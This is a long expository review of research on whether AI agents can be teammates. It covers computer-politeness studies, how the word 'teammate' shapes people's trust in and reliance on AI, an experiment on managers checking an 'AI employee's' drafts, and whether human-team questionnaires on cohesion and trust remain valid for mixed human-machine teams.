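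The researchers reject pretence as an explanation because none of their participants said they had been pretending. But the researchers also think participants were mistaken in denying that they were polite. If people can't accurately report whether they were polite, their failure to mention pretending is only weak evidence that they weren't pretending.

Reeves and Nass have a better reply to the suggestion that people were being polite to the programmer. Participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, so consideration for that person should have made them just as polite on the second machine.

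Another explanation, that people really believe the machine has a mind, fits badly with experienced users' insistence that computers have no feelings. *Anthropomorphism of computers* asks whether people could attribute human qualities to a machine mindlessly. They could, but this would be hard to distinguish from habit, because in both cases the user acts without thinking and denies it later. Attempts to separate thoughtful from mindless attribution have had mixed results, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.

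People don't treat machines exactly as they treat each other, so Reeves and Nass's slogan that media "equal" real life overstates the similarity. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told some participants that their interviewer was a human and others that it was a computer. Those who thought they were talking to a human tried harder to engage or appease the interviewer. Cooke and Myers saw a similar difference in their drone crews.

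### Politeness that disappeared

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated an early version of the politeness experiment, following the original scripts. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) In the original, with ten people in each group, people rated a computer 5.6 on average when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average of 5.7 in both cases, and their ratings varied by about the same amount in each.

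Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that praised itself would have been a novelty. Other research suggests that enthusiasm fades. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from traditional teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. People who chatted with a chatbot over a similar period liked it less with each conversation.

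The replication did not test this explanation, because everyone in it used a familiar kind of machine. Heyselaar finds that novelty also fits the mixed results of earlier studies, but the way the machines are sorted into novel and familiar looks convenient. Heyselaar classifies a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel but a voice-operated navigation system from 2005 as novel. The groups in the original study were also so small that chance may have exaggerated the effect.

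Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that participants now assume all computers are connected and so were polite on both. Both averages are close to the polite average in the original study, which is consistent with this. But the two studies were three decades apart and used different people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. It reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but an effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and attributes the difference to familiarity. But a 50-year-old has probably used computers for decades, so if familiarity matters, it may have to begin in childhood. That would fit a learned habit better than an inherited one, because an inherited habit should not have changed in thirty years.

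Research on newer machines is also mixed. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two samples, each of about 1,000 Americans, imagined joining a work team at a new job. They identified less with the team if it included a robot. In *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021) asked 549 people about roles, such as assembling products, held by a human, a computer system or an AI. Humans seemed more active when the role was part of a team, but machines did not. People in both studies judged descriptions, and they might respond differently to a machine they had worked beside for a month.

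Language-model agents give many more social cues than a desktop computer from the 1990s. They write fluently, answer what people have just said and do jobs that people usually do. Heyselaar's failure to find politeness towards a desktop therefore doesn't show that people will treat these agents as tools. If the novelty explanation is right, warmth towards them will fade, at least among people who grow up with them. The interviews about Team Agent can't test this, because the researchers spoke to each user only once. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow the same people for a year or more.

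### Talking about a synthetic pilot

People may also talk about a machine as if it were a person simply because it is convenient. "He's turning left" is quicker to say than "the software has started a left turn", and everyone in the crew understands it.

An experiment published in 2026 supports this explanation. Its 44 participants worked in pairs alongside a synthetic pilot in a simulated drone crew. The researchers counted how often participants spoke of the pilot as a person (personification) or as a thing (objectification). They compared these counts with the crew's performance and with questionnaires about trust and human-likeness.

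Personifying the pilot did not correlate with trusting it or seeing it as human-like, but people who objectified it more tended to find it less trustworthy and less human-like. Over time, the two people in a crew became more alike in how often they personified the pilot, perhaps because they picked up each other's way of talking. Their trust in the pilot also converged.

Neither way of speaking had a detectable link with team performance. With only 22 pairs, the study could have missed a modest link, but the result is still a reason not to treat a crew's pronouns as a sign of good teamwork. Trust may be more closely related to performance. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, used a similar simulation in which a person secretly played the autonomous member. Low-performing crews trusted that member less than other crews did, although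 their poor results may have caused the distrust.

Convenience explains what people say to each other in a busy cockpit, but it doesn't explain why a person filling in a questionnaire alone would be kind to a computer, since doing so saves no effort. Naming a machine, being polite to it and following its advice may well have different causes.

### Can treating something as a member make it one?

Some things exist only because people treat them in a certain way. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, and a woman is the treasurer of a chess club because its members elected her and let her manage the accounts. But an imaginary friend doesn't come into existence when a child's parents lay an extra place for him at dinner.

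Being on a team is partly a status that other people grant, like being treasurer. A manager can put an agent on the staff list and tell everyone to send it their bug reports. If they do and it handles the reports well, they come to depend on it. Treating it as a member has then helped make it a teammate by function, though it also had to be capable of the work. Roman historians report that the emperor Caligula planned to make his horse a consul, but the title wouldn't have enabled the horse to govern.

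A teammate by standing is owed things by the team and has obligations in return, and treating an agent as a teammate can supply only the first of these. A team can decide that it owes an agent credit in the annual report, but it can't give obligations to an agent that is incapable of having them. Someone who relies on such an agent to feel bad about letting her down is much like a child with an imaginary friend.

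The treatment that Nass's group observed is also a poor basis for calling a computer a teammate, because that status, like the status of money, depends on people's agreement. People who pay with a banknote readily agree that it is money, but the people who were polite to a computer insisted that they had not been, and presumably few of them would have agreed to admit it to a team.

The team that gave Team Agent a name and pronouns is a better candidate, because its members did so knowingly. Users elsewhere denied that the agent was a teammate, but they and this team could both be right if each team can decide its own membership. Even so, a team's decision would settle only the parts of membership that the team can grant.

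Reeves and Nass advise readers to worry less about whether media are the same as real people and more about whether people perceive them that way. That is good advice for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether machines can be teammates.

The results also leave the design question open, and both sides can use them. Reeves and Nass think a machine that follows social rules is easier to use because people already know the rules. But they warn that a computer shouldn't collect ratings of itself, since users will be too kind. A company that lets an agent ask its colleagues how it is doing could be making this mistake.

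The 1996 experiment divides people in the same way. Nass and colleagues saw an opportunity for designers to gain the benefits of team feeling just by reminding users that they depend on the computer, without changing how it works. Nass later had doubts about robot teammates. A critic such as Shneiderman could find the same result alarming, because the students who expected a shared evaluation thought more highly of information that was identical for everyone and moved towards a ranking that a formula had derived from their own. The 1996 paper doesn't report whether the students' final rankings were any better, so it can't show whether feeling part of a team helped them.

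## What the word "teammate" does to trust and reliance

Hana checks supplier invoices at a building firm. Last month the firm called its invoice software an "AI tool". Now an announcement introduces it as "your new AI teammate", although the software is the same. People who dislike the word fear that it sets off a chain of effects:

1. Hana credits the software with more of a mind, such as goals and judgement of its own.
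2. She therefore trusts it more.
3. Because she trusts it more, she relies on it more and checks less of its work.
4. She misses mistakes that she would have caught before.

Researchers have some evidence on each step, but they have mostly studied the steps separately, with different people and different systems, so the whole chain is less certain than any single step. For example, if the word raises trust mainly among people who rarely use the software, and trust increases reliance mainly among people who use it every day, the word may not make anyone rely on the software more.

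### From the word to a mind

Psychologists call the first step mind perception. People can attribute agency (planning and choosing) or experience (feeling) to something. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, *Human Factors*, published online June 2026) tests whether the word "teammate" affects either attribution.

In their clearest test, 505 students imagined that a new AI system was joining their team. Some read that it was a "tool" and others that it was a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" credited it with more agency and experience.

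In another of their experiments, a milder contrast had a weaker effect. 485 students imagined a newcomer who was either a person or an AI system. The text called the newcomer a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, the AI system scored 4.68 for agency as a teammate and 4.35 as a support. A gap that large would appear about 6 per cent of the time even if the word made no difference. The word had no detectable effect on the AI system's ratings for experience. It made no difference to ratings of a human newcomer, presumably because everyone already assumes that a person has a mind.

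The difference between the labels is small compared with the difference between people and machines. Human newcomers averaged 5.91 for experience and AI newcomers 2.65, so the students who read "teammate" were far from seeing the software as a colleague with feelings.

Longer descriptions can have a similar effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 participants either one of three short videos or no video. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might connect with their users. All participants then rated how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale and the others 2.40. The machine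 and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but they did change some attitudes, such as trust or confidence in using the models.

People's reactions to an AI may depend a good deal on which mental qualities its description suggests. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that describing AI as sentient changed people's reactions more, on average, than describing it as autonomous. "Teammate" suggests both sentience and autonomy, so its effects are harder to predict than those of a word that suggests only one.

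### Effects that can cancel out

Calling software a "teammate" could make people keener to use it by leading them to credit it with a mind, but the word could also put them off. Suppose "teammate" raises Hana's rating of the software's agency by half a point, and each extra point of agency adds 0.4 to her rating of its usefulness. The indirect effect on usefulness is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points. If the word also irritates her enough to lower her usefulness rating by 0.2 points, the total effect is zero. A researcher who compared only the average usefulness ratings would miss both effects and conclude that the word does nothing.

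Harris-Watson and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in their comparison of "teammate" with "tool". They separated the effect that ran through agency from the direct effect, which is what remained after they had taken mind perception into account:

| Students' rating of the AI | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Direct effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| How useful it would be | +0.10 | −0.27 |
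| How easy it would be to interact with | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| How much they intended to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The label had no significant overall relationship with two of the students' three ratings. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may also make people feel threatened or worry about their jobs, but they did not test this.

The direct effects are less certain than they look. The researchers could randomly assign which word students read, but not whether they saw agency in the AI. Students who like technology may rate any AI system as both more capable of planning and more useful. The analysis would then overestimate how much perceived agency raises ratings of usefulness. Because the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect, the direct effect would look more negative than it is. The negative direct effects also did not appear consistently across the paper's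 three studies. The safer conclusion is that "teammate" did not make the students noticeably keener to use the AI, rather than that it put them off.

### What people are told and what they see

In the same paper, 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week described a real system and rated how far it was a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it, and they were also more accepting of it on every measure. These results don't show that calling an AI a teammate increases acceptance, because the survey measured role perception (what people themselves think a system is), while the experiments tested role presentation (what people are told it is).

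The distinction matters because people can come to see a machine as a teammate as a result of good service. If Hana's software has saved her from several expensive mistakes, she may come to regard it as a teammate. Another firm can't get the same result by calling bad software a teammate. Its staff may even find the name annoying, because it draws attention to what the software fails to do.

Describing an AI as a teammate sometimes doesn't change how people see it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system in recruiting or science. About 150 of the participants read about an AI described as either a teammate or a tool, then placed it on a scale from 1, a tool, to 100, a teammate. Both groups thought it was mostly a tool. The average rating was 28 among those who had read about a tool and 31 among those who had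 read about a teammate, a difference well within chance.

People who saw the AI more as a teammate still reported more cohesion with it (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match). But part of this correlation probably arises because the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that she and the AI "form a social unit", which counted as seeing it as a teammate, will very likely also agree that she has a good relationship with it, which counted as cohesion.

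People who actually worked with a language model gave similar answers. In a study presented at a 2026 conference, participants tried to solve a mystery with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those who saw it as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion, and their conversations with it were more collaborative and positive. The researchers thought designers could encourage such conversations without hurting performance. But this too is a link between perception and feeling, and a pleasant conversation may have made people see the model as a colleague.

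### From a mind to trust and reliance

The evidence on trust is mixed. In *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2024) asked people about AI systems they had not yet worked with. Calling the system a tool instead of a teammate made people feel slightly more secure in their jobs and slightly more willing to adopt it. In a later experiment, described in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work live with a commercial language model on a task where each side depended on the other. They report that presenting the model as a teammate raised trust and made people write to it in a more positive tone.

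The two results can both be right. An employee may feel threatened by an AI "teammate" that has only been announced, then warm to it once it answers her fluently. The experiments also measured different things, since someone can trust a system's work and still fear for her job because of it. The later experiment is better evidence about trust in current products because people used a real system. But higher trust is only a problem if the system doesn't deserve it, and we can't tell from this result how often people accepted the model's mistakes.

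Harris-Watson and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, a judgment that something is reliable and competent, from affective trust, a sense that it cares. Calling something a "teammate" rather than a "tool" raised cognitive trust through perceived agency and affective trust through perceived experience. Hana might therefore become more willing to confide in the software but no more willing to approve its invoices.

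Evidence on reliance supports treating agency and experience separately. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental states. The participants then made decisions, which they could change after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, took its advice much more often. Those who credited it with more experience tended to take it less. Perhaps they thought a system with feelings would be less objective, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

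If these relationships are causal, a word that raises both kinds of attribution could increase reliance through one and decrease it through the other. Whether they are causal is very uncertain, because the researchers measured people's existing beliefs about the model and did not change them. People who use language models a lot may both think them intelligent and follow their advice, without one causing the other.

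### When more reliance does harm

More reliance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which Hana accepts the software's answer, $a$ the software's accuracy and $h$ her own. If she can't tell which particular answers are wrong, their combined accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1-r) \cdot h$$

Suppose she has 2,000 invoices to approve or reject and would get 75 per cent of them right on her own. Half the invoices are routine, and the software gets 90 per cent of those right. The other half are unusual, and it gets only 60 per cent right.

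| How Hana relies on the software | Routine invoices right, of 1,000 | Unusual invoices right, of 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half its answers on both kinds | 825 | 675 | 75% |
| Accepts nine in ten on both kinds | 885 | 615 | 75% |
| Accepts all on routine invoices and none on unusual ones | 900 | 750 | 82.5% |

If the new name made her accept nine answers in ten instead of five, she would make as many mistakes as before. Sixty mistakes would move from the routine invoices to the unusual ones, which might matter if the unusual invoices were larger. To become more accurate overall, she has to rely on the software more where it is good than where it is bad. Her overall accuracy in this example is $0.75 + 0.075(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ is her reliance on routine invoices and $r_2$ is her reliance on unusual ones, so it depends only on the difference between the two.

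Workers tend to rely on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it is less accurate. If Hana accepted half of the AI's answers on routine invoices and nine in ten on unusual ones, her accuracy would fall to 72 per cent.

The tie at 75 per cent comes from the invented numbers, in which the software is on average as accurate as Hana. If it were more accurate than her on average, a word that encouraged relying on it more everywhere would do some good, but if it were less accurate, the word would do harm. So higher reliance after the word "teammate" isn't by itself evidence of a problem.

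The example also shows why over-reliance is hard to count. Researchers often count every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. By this measure, Hana's best strategy includes 100 cases of over-reliance, because she accepts all of the software's answers on routine invoices and 100 of them are wrong. Yet she would do worse if she rejected its routine answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects to this measure because it mixes up the ability to judge how likely the AI is to be right with the ability to choose well given that judgment. The measure also ignores how much was at stake in the choice. Following a wrong answer matters less if the person's own judgment was about as likely to be wrong.

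### Experiments in which the machine makes mistakes

People sometimes accept a machine's mistakes, whatever they call the machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as usually unintentional, which suggests that telling Hana to be careful may not be enough. But under-reliance can be the bigger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right, but missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct advice. A word that made them slightly more trusting might therefore have improved their scores. However, when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned more than 10 per cent of their correct answers.

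Another experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), used questions on which the AI had low confidence. One kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance. That seems too pessimistic, because people showed no sign of doing worse with help than without it, even on the questions the AI got wrong.

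In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judging AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when the researchers had planted errors. This is partly because the task is harder, since a person can correctly approve a clean draft without reading it but has to find a planted error to get credit.

These experiments compared kinds of assistance, not names for it. To test the whole chain, researchers have to change how people describe a system and then measure what those people do when it is wrong. Very few experiments do this. Of the researchers whose labelling experiments have been described so far, only Chen and colleagues went on to do it. Nine months after their first study, they showed the videos to a new group in an experiment with 604 people. The participants then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious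 language model called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance and made some of them wrong or inconsistent.

The companion video again made people credit language models with more mental capacities, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. The only difference was that people who had watched the machine video relied on Theta less than the others did when its responses were inconsistent. So a description can change what people believe about a system's mind without changing how much they rely on it, at least for short factual questions. Explaining how a system works may make people more cautious than avoiding a friendly name does. But the companion video presented language models as companions, not teammates, and no participant had to approve a colleague's work.

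### An AI employee on the organisation chart

The experiment closest to Hana's situation used the word "employee". In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper from March 2026, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave 813 managers in finance and human resources up to 20 minutes to check five documents containing errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

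On average, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But in the researchers' earlier survey, 23 per cent of managers had said that their own company already listed AI agents on an organisation or work chart. Among these managers the label did seem to matter. The table gives the effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool", in percentage points:

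| Outcome | All managers | Company has no AI agents on its chart | Company has AI agents on its chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for catching errors | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requests for a further review, when asking could cost money | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Share of accountability managers gave themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

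The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. In the last group it fell by about 16 per cent, from 44 to about 37 out of 100. Wiles and colleagues suggest that "AI employee" sounds like empty talk until a company makes it official. The human-employee label had no similar effect, so the word "employee" alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

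The managers' extra requests for review were often sensible. The experiment paid them for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most. In companies with AI agents on the chart, the employee label made managers' requests for review correspond more closely to how badly they had done. In a real firm, a second reviewer might therefore catch some of the mistakes the first one missed, but the review would take another person's time.

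The result doesn't closely match the worry that the word "teammate" makes people trust a machine more and so check its work less. If managers had checked less because they trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have felt more confident about signing off its work, and there was no sign that they did. Their sense of accountability did change, so they may have checked less because they felt that the errors were ALEX-3's problem. If so, a company could improve checking more by telling managers that they are accountable for the document than by trying to lower their trust in the software.

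The finding about the charts is fragile, though. If about 23 per cent of the 813 managers came from companies with such charts, there were only around 60 such managers for each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign which companies put agents on their charts. Companies with agents on their charts were more often large, and their managers used AI more. The researchers found that neither company size, industry nor AI use produced the same pattern, but other differences between the companies might.

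The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool version read that they had recently started using the software, while those in the other version read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a system less after six months of acceptable work, whatever it is called. The second version also named the system and said it had drafted the documents itself, whereas in the tool version the manager had produced them with the tool.

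Most popular accounts of the experiment drop these qualifications. BCG, the consultancy where three of the researchers work, says in its summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee". It doesn't mention that the drop occurred in only one group of managers. Fortune (2026) also presented it as a general effect. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which cites a July 2026 version of the paper, says managers review less carefully the moment they start thinking of an AI as a coworker. An account by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) was more careful and tied the 16 per cent drop to a particular group of managers.

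Neither this experiment nor the one with Theta shows what would happen to Hana. Neither used the word "teammate" or followed people who had worked with the same system for months and learned where it goes wrong. Both also tested systems that produce answers or drafts, whereas an agent like Team Agent can act before anyone reviews its work. Researchers could run a better test by giving one agent to many real teams and varying only its name. They would plant errors both in work the agent usually does well and in work it usually does badly, then see whether the name makes people rely on the agent more everywhere or makes them worse at telling the two kinds of work apart.

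## Whether measures made for human teams work for mixed teams

Researchers usually infer trust and cohesion from questionnaires, because they can't count either one the way they count the errors a person misses. Many of the questions come from research on human teams, and some become odd when a teammate is a machine. For instance, one cohesion questionnaire for work teams has people rate whether their team would like to spend time together outside work hours. Someone whose only teammate is a program can still choose a number from 1 to 9, but it is hard to say what the number measures.

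Whether a measure made for human teams works for mixed teams is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A measure can give consistent results without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can show the same weight every morning and still be a poor measure of fitness.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Researchers who use a questionnaire nearly always report its internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to its items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $r$, it is

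$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Suppose a scale named "team cohesion" has six items that all ask, in slightly different words, whether an agent is pleasant. If the answers have an average correlation of 0.8, Cronbach's alpha is 4.8 / 5, or 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent even though none of the items ask about cohesion.

A trust scale can look consistent even when respondents find some of its items meaningless. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used an eleven-item scale of trust in AI that draws on a theory of trust between people. Alpha was 0.94 for "human-like trust" and 0.95 for trust in how well the AI functions. But two of the human-like items, about whether the AI cares about people's well-being and is sincerely concerned about their problems, overlapped so much that the researchers had to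 adjust their statistical model. A respondent who thinks a program can't care about anything might well give both items the same middling answer, which would make the scale look more consistent.

Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, such as whether scores predict behaviour or whether people understand the items as intended. Researchers don't always provide it. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), a review of a 16-item questionnaire about robots, records a measure of reliability but no test of validity.

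### What each member knows

Shared mental models are the expectations that team members have in common. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides them into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles. To measure them in human teams, researchers often ask each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as altitude and photo quality, are related, and then compare the ratings. They also need to check whether the ratings are accurate, because two people can share a mistake.

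A language-model agent can fill in the same ratings, but they may have little to do with what it does during a mission, and they might change if someone reworded the question. A person's ratings are useful because she presumably draws on the same knowledge when she acts. A better test would be to have the person and the agent each predict what the other will do in a set of situations, then compare the predictions with what happens. This measures their expectations about behaviour, but not the reasons behind them.

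High agreement between team members isn't always good. The National Academies expect members with different roles to know different things. If a navigator and a program gave identical answers about everything, one of them might be redundant.

Team situation awareness is, roughly, whether each member knows what is happening in the parts of the situation that matter for their job, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A common way to measure it is to pause a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask each member about the situation. People can't attend to everything, so if the photographer in a drone crew can state the altitude limit for the next target, she must have noticed it.

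The same answer from a program shows much less, because the program may store every altitude and never use the one that matters. Team Agent, for example, could retrieve an old note and still treat it as current. So researchers have to test whether a program can work out what a fact implies, such as that the new limit rules out the planned photo, and whether it acts on that implication.

The pause can also affect what it is supposed to measure. A question about the altitude limit may remind the photographer to check, and it may remind a language-model agent too, because the question becomes part of the text the agent works from. But researchers can question a copy of the agent while the original carries on, which gives them a cleaner test than they could run on a person.

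### Cohesion

Cohesion is the bond that makes team members want to stay and work together. Researchers usually measure it in human teams by giving every member a questionnaire, checking that the answers roughly agree, and averaging them.

It is unclear what the machine should contribute to this average. An agent could rate how much it wants to stay on the team, but nobody knows whether the rating would reflect a real wish. Researchers could instead record whether it keeps helping after finishing its own task. But staying on the team is not evidence of attachment if the agent can't leave. Researchers measuring cohesion therefore tend to ask only the people. In a team of one person and one program, the "team cohesion" score is then one person's opinion, which can't be checked against anyone else's.

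Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, tried to build a better scale for the US Army. They collected 134 items, mostly from scales for human teams, and cut these to 82 using ratings from 11 experts. Then 294 West Point cadets watched short clips from the television series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, in which people and robots worked together well or badly, and rated each team's cohesion. Only nine items passed all the statistical tests.

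The cadets also filled in the ten-item work-team questionnaire after each of 18 clips. Its published structure, which divides cohesion into three parts, didn't fit their answers after any clip. Neubauer and colleagues dropped the item about time outside work only because it didn't group properly with the others. An item that makes little sense for a robot can still pass a statistical test if people answer it consistently.

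Four of the nine remaining items are about complementarity, which means having different skills that make up for one another's weaknesses. Neubauer and colleagues count this as part of cohesion, but it seems closer to a good division of labour. A carpenter and her saw complement each other well without any bond between them. Researchers who keep only the items that work best for mixed teams could end up with a scale that measures something other than cohesion.

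### Trust between members

Questionnaires about trust between people measure whether someone thinks another person is competent, honest and caring. To measure a machine's trust in a person, engineers could use its estimate of how likely the person is to do a task properly. One experiment in Hughes and Habli's review of the field explored cues that a machine could use to make this estimate. The estimate could be a sensible basis for how much work the machine hands over. But it resembles only the competence part of trust, since the machine has nothing to lose if the person fails.

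Questionnaires about people's trust in robots can also cause problems, because people may think some of the questions don't apply. In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people mark items as not applicable to a particular robot, or to robots in general. People used these options, particularly for items about the social side of trust. Offering the options made no statistical difference to average scores. That is reassuring if only a rough average is needed, but it doesn't show that the items make sense. Without the options, people who think a question is meaningless have to choose a number anyway, and their numbers may happen to average out.

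One remedy is to remove the items that don't suit machines. *Mortal vs. Machine* proposes a scale for comparing trust in people and robots that covers only ability and shared priorities. It excludes benevolence because current robots can't show genuine goodwill. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out one of the main ways colleagues differ from equipment. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) instead offers a new nine-item scale of emotional trust, meant to suit both human and AI assistants. It argues that existing scales, some of them taken from research on personal relationships, lack rigorous validation for AI.

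The trust questionnaire that researchers use most often for AI was designed for machines and was supposed to measure a single thing. When Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested it with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, the answers fitted two things better, trust and distrust. Someone who relies on an agent's arithmetic but suspects its maker's motives could score high on both, and a single score would place her in the middle with people who have no opinion.

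Questions about the team as a whole are also ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person asked how much she trusts her team may not count the AI as part of it. If the researcher tells her to include it, the instruction may lead her to see the AI as a teammate and so change her answer.

### When equal scores mean unequal trust

Suppose Leila works with a colleague, Tom, and with an agent, and she rates both on the same items. Researchers often describe the answer to an item like this:

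$$\text{item} = \tau + \lambda \cdot \text{trust} + \text{error}$$

Here $\tau$ is the expected answer if trust were zero, $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with each extra point of trust, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same whether the partner is a human or a machine.

Let $\lambda$ be 1 for both partners, and let $\tau$ be 1 for people and 1.5 for machines. The machine's baseline might be higher because the item asks about consistency, which people expect of any machine. If Leila gives both partners a 5, then, ignoring error, her trust in Tom is 5 − 1 = 4 and her trust in the agent is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. A researcher who compared only the scores would conclude that she trusts them equally.

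A difference in $\lambda$ also distorts measured changes in trust. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 for the agent and Leila's trust in each partner rose by two points, her rating of Tom would rise by two and her rating of the agent by only one. Trust in the agent would seem harder to build, although her trust in both had risen equally.

When Leila answers the item "I could tell this teammate something private" about Tom, she considers whether he would keep her secret and whether he would think less of her. When she answers it about the agent, she may think about who can read its records. She might refuse to confide in an agent whose work she trusts completely, because her manager can read the chat. In that case $\lambda$ is close to zero and the item mostly measures her view of the company's data policy. Another user might confide in an agent he considers unreliable because it won't gossip, which would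 raise $\tau$.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps, checking whether the same items group together for human and machine partners (configural invariance), then whether the items' loadings $\lambda$ are equal (metric), then whether their baselines $\tau$ are equal too (scalar). Comparing average trust in people with average trust in machines requires all three. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) ran such tests across nationalities. The items grouped the same way and had equal loadings, but some needed different baselines. Since baselines can differ by nationality, they may well also differ between human and machine partners.

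Neubauer and colleagues' results show how little internal consistency reveals about this. They compared answers about cohesive and uncohesive teams, using a statistic similar to alpha. The table gives five of their subscales:

| Subscale | Consistency, cohesive teams | Consistency, uncohesive teams | Same grouping | Same $\lambda$ | Same $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cohesion | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | No | No |
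| Commitment to the task | 0.93 | 0.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Belonging | 0.79 | 0.83 | No | No | No |
| Complementarity | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Morale | 0.74 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Morale had the lowest reported consistency of any subscale, yet it passed every test of invariance. Social cohesion was among the most consistent subscales but failed at the second step of those tests. The tests compared good teams with bad ones, so morale might still fail a test comparing human partners with machine partners.

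The tests also cannot detect a shift in baseline that is the same for every item. If every item's baseline were half a point higher for machines, with $\lambda$ equal to 1 throughout, the data would look exactly as they would if people trusted machines half a point more. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence beyond the answers, such as how much risky work people hand to each partner.

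### Five kinds of team under one name

Even a valid scale may give misleading results if researchers combine scores from very different teams. Hughes and Habli classified 54 studies from 53 papers by how the members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. They found five main types:

| Type | Studies | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person and one AI act in turn, with one of them in charge | An AI suggests what an image shows and a person decides |
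| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members have different roles and share the lead | Two people and an AI photograph targets from the air |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth in different roles, with one in charge | A cooking game in which each does part of the work |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the same role and the lead | Two players trying to score in a video game |
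| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the same role and the lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The other 12 studies had less common combinations. The assistant type makes up a third of the 54 studies, less than the nearly half that Qadri and colleagues' summary suggests. However, 29 studies had one member in charge throughout. These figures are approximate. One researcher did the coding, and the search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it could miss research on "human-autonomy teams".

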